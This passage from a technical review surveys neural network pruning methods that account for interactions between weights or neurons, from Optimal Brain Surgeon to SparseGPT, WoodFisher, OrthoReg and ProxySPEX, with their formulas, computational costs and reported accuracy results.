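Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessians in every problem they studied were "strongly non-diagonal", with many cross derivatives as large as the diagonal entries. One test used a network with nine weights that had learned the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage chose, left a network that couldn't relearn XOR. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a different weight and reached zero error without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes chose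 correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

On the MONK's problems, three small benchmarks based on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that matched the accuracy of earlier networks with 58, 39 and 39. Those networks were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but weren't pruned, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the cross terms.

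*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, compared the method directly with diagonal pruning. They pruned a 65-weight network that controls a voltage in a photocopier. The test error was 0.0124 before pruning. With 34 weights left, it was 0.012 for Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 for Optimal Brain Damage with retraining. On an artificial classification problem, Optimal Brain Surgeon also had the lower training error over most of the range, but it deteriorated after the 24th of 64 weights was removed, perhaps because the second-order approximation no longer held.

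Part of the difference in test error may come from retraining. Hassibi and colleagues suggest that retraining a pruned network makes it fit noise in the training data again, a problem Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids. The difference in training error is better evidence that the diagonal method deleted the wrong weights.

### What the inverse Hessian costs

A network with n weights has about n²/2 distinct second derivatives. Hassibi and Stork avoid inverting this matrix directly. Near a minimum of the squared error, the Hessian of a network with one output is roughly the average of xxᵀ over the training examples, where x lists the slopes of the output with respect to every weight and xxᵀ is the table of all products of two slopes. They start with a simple matrix that is easy to invert and add one example at a time. With P examples in total, each one changes the inverse from G to

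G − Gx(Gx)ᵀ / (P + xᵀGx).

One pass through the data gives the whole inverse, but the work grows as Pn², and the method repeats it for every deleted weight. For a version of the image classifier MobileNet with 6.1 million weights, half the matrix has about 1.9 × 10¹³ entries, or 74 terabytes at four bytes each. Deleting half the weights one at a time would take about three million passes.

Hassibi and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping only the five directions in which the error curves least. This version left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full method. They concluded that the cross terms they had dropped were important.

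A more successful shortcut keeps the slopes instead of the matrix. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues use the slopes of the loss on K training examples and approximate the Hessian by their average products. Without any adjustment of the other weights, the estimated damage from deleting a set S is then

(1/2K) Σ (Σ gₖᵢwᵢ)²,

where gₖᵢ is the slope for weight i on example k, the inner sum runs over the weights in S and the outer sum over the examples. Expanding the square gives every cross term within S. A few hundred examples are enough in practice, so for MobileNet this means storing about 2 billion slopes instead of 19 trillion second derivatives. Evaluating the cross terms for one given set is therefore fairly cheap. The number of possible sets is as large as before.

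### Keeping some of the cross terms

Many later methods keep only the cross terms within a layer or a smaller block. Layer-by-layer reconstruction, for example, tries to keep each layer's outputs the same on a sample of inputs. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, applied this idea to language models with more than 100 billion parameters. For one output of a layer, with inputs xⱼ and changes δwⱼ to its weights, the average squared change is

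Σ (average of xⱼxₖ) · δwⱼδwₖ, summing over all j and k.

Two weights therefore interact if they feed the same output and their inputs are correlated. Weights that feed different outputs of the layer have no cross term, because the squared changes in those outputs simply add. All outputs share the same table of input products, which has only 16.8 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The method treats weights in different layers as independent, and it treats equal errors in different outputs as equally important, regardless of how later layers use those outputs. *CORP*, the 2026 method described earlier, makes a similar repair after deleting whole MLP channels.

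WoodFisher, which Singh and Alistarh published in 2020, works on all layers together. In large networks it divides the weights into blocks and keeps only the cross terms within each block. It also scores each weight as if only that weight were deleted. In the earlier example with A, B and C, deleting the two lowest-scoring weights at once would remove A and B, for a predicted rise of 0.38 and an actual rise of 3.80. Using the diagonal scores instead would remove C and either A or B, for an actual rise of only 1.5. So when scores are added up for many deletions at once, those that include cross terms can lead to worse choices than those that don't.

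*A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022), by Kwon and colleagues, prunes attention heads and MLP neurons. It first chooses which units to delete, ignoring cross terms. It then keeps the number of deletions in each layer fixed and uses a greedy search to revise which units are deleted, taking into account the cross terms between units in the same layer. The search can therefore avoid deleting a pair of units that look unimportant separately but do a lot of damage when both are removed.

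For the 86,016 neurons in the six layers discussed at the start, one sixth of all pairs lie within a layer, so the rearrangement ignores the other five sixths. It also can't change the number of deletions per layer. In the earlier example with two blocks of 101 neurons, pruning by single-neuron scores wrongly deletes all of block A. If each block is a layer, the rearrangement can't correct this, because it can't move any deletions to block B.

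All these methods calculate their cross terms on the intact network, so they can't detect that a and b are redundant in min(1, a + b), whose second derivatives are all zero at the intact values.

### Choosing the whole set at once

Yu and colleagues turn the choice of weights into an optimisation problem. Each weight has a variable yᵢ that is 1 if they delete it and 0 if they keep it. For a fixed number of deletions, they minimise

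½ Σ wᵢyᵢ Hᵢⱼ wⱼyⱼ, summing over all i and j.

A cross term counts only if both of its weights are deleted. Exact solvers can't handle this problem for a network of realistic size, so these methods start with a reasonable set of weights to delete and improve it by swapping deleted weights for kept ones. Calculating the effect of a swap requires only three numbers: the restored weight's contribution to the damage, the newly deleted weight's contribution, and the cross term between the two, which no longer counts because one of them has been restored.

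For example, the three cancelling neurons from earlier have single effects of 4, 4 and 1, with cross terms of −8 between the first and second, 4 between the first and third, and −4 between the second and third. Suppose we start by deleting the first and third, for a total damage of 9. Restoring the third lowers the damage by its single effect plus its cross term with the first, 1 + 4 = 5. Deleting the second then adds its single effect plus its cross term with the first, 4 − 8 = −4. The swap lowers the damage from 9 to 0 and leads to the pair that ranks last by single scores.

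The search compares each deleted weight with at most 21 candidates, stops after at most 50 rounds, and skips swaps expected to bring almost no improvement. To choose the starting set, Yu and colleagues divide the weights into random groups, delete the smallest weights in each group, and repeat this several times. They keep the version with the lowest loss on a sample of data.

The following table compares the accuracy, in percent, of their joint choice with that of two separate rankings. None of the three methods adjusts the remaining weights here.

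| Network and share of weights deleted | Before pruning | Smallest weights first | WoodFisher scores | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet, 95% | 94.0 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| CIFARNet, 90% | 79.8 | 49.9 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| ResNet20, 80% | 91.4 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| MobileNet, 60% | 72.0 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

The joint choice clearly helped the three smaller networks when few weights remained. With half the weights deleted, the three methods were within about 1.3 percentage points of one another on every network. On MobileNet, the largest, the joint choice was never clearly better. The method also checks the actual loss of its candidates, so some of the gain may come from that check rather than from the cross terms.

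Adjusting the remaining weights made a much larger difference on MobileNet. Yu and colleagues compute one adjustment for all the deleted weights together, using the part of the inverse Hessian that covers them. With 70% of the weights deleted, this adjustment raised accuracy from 7.6% to 55.1% when the deleted weights were chosen jointly. Accuracy was similar when the weights were ranked separately, at 55.5% for deleting the smallest weights first and 56.1% for using WoodFisher scores. WoodFisher's own adjustment reached only 29.4%. This may be because an adjustment designed for a single deletion can compensate by changing a weight that will also be deleted.

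In the largest network tested, the cross terms mattered for adjusting the remaining weights but not for choosing which weights to delete. Similarly, in the experiments by El Halabi and colleagues, separate scores nearly matched joint selection on larger networks when the weights were refitted in both cases. On ResNet20 with 80% of the weights deleted, however, the adjustment lowered the accuracy of the joint choice from 61.3% to 51.3%, below the 62.6% that WoodFisher reached with its own adjustment. Large deletions and adjustments may move the network too far for the quadratic approximation to remain accurate.

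*Fast as CHITA* (2023) solves a similar problem without forming the Hessian. Because the estimated damage is a sum of squares, the choice of weights becomes a regression problem, with the slopes as data and a limit on the number of nonzero weights. The paper reports much less running time and less memory than existing methods at comparable accuracy, so its main advance is a more efficient search. A multi-stage version improved accuracy.

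### Learned masks

Another method trains the on-off coefficients themselves instead of using second derivatives. Each neuron's output is multiplied by a coefficient between 0 and 1, and training lowers the sum of the loss and a penalty on the coefficients. The slope of the loss with respect to each coefficient depends on the current values of all the others, so a neuron's coefficient can stop falling once its duplicate's coefficient has become small. This accounts for interactions without calculating a term for every pair, but it requires many training steps.

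The last step, converting fractions back to whole neurons, can still go wrong. Suppose the redundant pair has coefficients u and v, an output of min(1, u + v) and a penalty of 0.1 · (u + v). Starting from 1 and 1, both coefficients fall together until they reach ½, because lowering them further would reduce the output by more than it reduces the penalty. Their total is correct, since one neuron's worth of output is enough. But the two coefficients are equal, so a cut-off above ½ deletes both neurons and a cut-off below ½ deletes neither. A learned mask therefore needs some way of pushing coefficients towards 0 or 1 before the final cut.

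Lin and colleagues mention DMCP, a pruning method that uses continuous masks, as a less compute-intensive alternative to searching over layer sizes. They add that it needs extra optimisation and careful tuning.

### Training filters to interact less

Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, take the opposite approach. They change the network so that simple sums become more accurate. They start from the squared first-order score for filters, whose sum leaves out a product for every pair. For filters with weights wᵢ and gradients gᵢ, that product is

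2 · (wᵢ · gᵢ)(wⱼ · gⱼ),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. To make these products small, they train the network with an extra penalty that pushes the filters in each layer to be orthonormal, meaning at right angles to one another and of length 1. If W is a layer's table of filters, the penalty is the sum of the absolute entries of WᵀW − I, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Layers with more filters get more weight.

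The derivation doesn't guarantee that the products disappear. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if their gradients are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), both scores are 1 and the omitted product is 2. Lubana and colleagues bound a sum over all pairs of filters that leaves out the gradients, but in the actual error each pair is multiplied by its own gradients. A better reason to expect some benefit is that filters at right angles have uncorrelated outputs if the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Uncorrelated outputs are one of the cases where adding up single-neuron effects is safe. Real inputs meet these conditions only roughly.

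The best evidence is therefore their direct test of the sum. They deleted random groups of 10% to 40% of the filters in VGG-13, an image classifier, and compared the squared change in loss with the sum of the single-filter scores over 100 trials. As the groups grew, the correlation between the two fell to nearly zero in the ordinary network but stayed high in the one trained with the penalty.

After pruning and retraining, accuracy was usually higher too. With 75% of VGG-13's filters deleted, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, was 65.4%, compared with 63.9% for the best of five other methods. Lubana and colleagues used two rounds of pruning for their method and five for the others. Pruning in small batches without the penalty can take far longer. Lubana and colleagues calculate that deleting 84% of ResNet-34's filters at 2% per round takes 42 rounds.

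Better sums explain only part of the gain in accuracy. In another experiment, they pruned half of VGG-13's filters early in training and then finished training. Accuracy was 71.3% with the penalty and 66.2% with ordinary training and similar pruning scores, but the unpruned ordinary network reached only 66.1%. The network trained with the penalty beat that by five points even after pruning, so its training must account for much of the gain. On MobileNet, which has less redundancy, the same experiment gave 67.7% with the penalty and 68.0% without it.

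The penalty covers only filters in the same layer, so it misses interactions between layers. Lubana and colleagues argue that filters in different layers are independent because their outputs are dissimilar, but a neuron that feeds another interacts with it even if their activations are dissimilar. The method also changes the network before scoring it, so it can't be used to explain how an existing model works.

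### Estimating interactions directly

Some work tries to measure how groups of units act together without using second derivatives. The theory behind *FAIR-Pruner* includes a term for these interactions, but the algorithm never estimates it. Instead, Lin and colleagues rank the units in each layer twice, once by how differently each unit responds to different classes of image and once by how much its removal is estimated to change the loss. For each m, they check what share of the m units with the least varied responses are also among the m units with the largest estimated effects. They then delete the m units with the least varied responses, using the largest m for which this share stays below a chosen limit.

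This helps decide how much to prune from each layer. With a limit of 10%, for example, the rule can never delete more than about 53% of a layer, because larger sets must overlap by more than 10%. But it doesn't detect redundancy. Exact duplicates get identical scores in each ranking, so the rule can delete both copies.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, look at the information that groups of neurons carry about the correct label. Their measure, the O-information, compares the entropy, or uncertainty, of a group of n variables Z with the entropies of its parts:

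Ω = (n − 2) · H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

Here H is entropy. Ω is positive when shared information dominates, as with three copies of one random bit (Ω = 1), and negative when information available only from the combination dominates, as with two random bits and their XOR (Ω = −1).

They trained 20 small networks on handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer, they tested every group of up to six neurons and extended the best groups one neuron at a time. Shared information dominated in the first layer, and combined information dominated in the last. When they retrained only the neurons with the most combined information and froze the rest, accuracy fell less than when they chose the neurons to retrain at random or by each neuron's individual information about the label.

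This measures information in the activations, not whether the neurons' effects add up. The retraining test doesn't show that either, because it measures how well a subnetwork can learn. Clauw and colleagues also estimate entropy with a Gaussian model, which depends only on correlations between pairs of transformed variables. Two bits and their XOR have no such correlations, so this estimate would give 0 instead of −1.

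Testing all groups of six took 38,760 evaluations per layer in these networks. A layer with 14,336 neurons has about 1.2 × 10²² groups of six.

Sparse interaction models avoid testing every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to find interactions among more than 1,000 input features, such as the words in a text, but it can fail if the assumption is false. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also assumes that important interactions contain smaller important ones. For example, if three features interact strongly, some pairs among them usually do too. In tests on two models, over 80% of the subsets that this pattern predicts were among the strongest terms. On input features, *ProxySPEX* needed about a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX* to make equally accurate predictions.

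Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took groups of three neighbouring layers, with 96 heads per group, and zeroed random subsets of heads 5,000 times, each time measuring accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They fitted a series of small decision trees to these results, with each tree correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree that checks one head and then another can represent their interaction. The fitted trees translate exactly into a sum of terms for single heads, pairs and larger groups, and the method keeps only the largest terms. With few terms left, a standard integer-programming solver can search directly for the best set of heads.

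The comparison is fair because they fitted an additive model, like the one by Shah and colleagues, to the same 5,000 ablations. The heads selected with the interaction model gave higher test accuracy at every pruning level they tried, in early, middle and late layers. These heads also beat the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. But the test used only 111 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points at 70% accuracy, so small differences aren't reliable.

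Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. This offers some support for methods that keep only same-layer cross terms, although the experiment couldn't detect interactions between distant layers.

Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds, so 5,000 of them took roughly two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. Butler and colleagues suggest that the number of runs should grow as n · log₂ n. By that rule, sampling 86,016 neurons at the same density would take about 11 million runs, or more than seven months on the same processor. The rule assumes that most random ablations leave a working model. Zeroing half the neurons in several MLP layers might almost always destroy the model's performance, and the results would then contain little information about which neurons interact.
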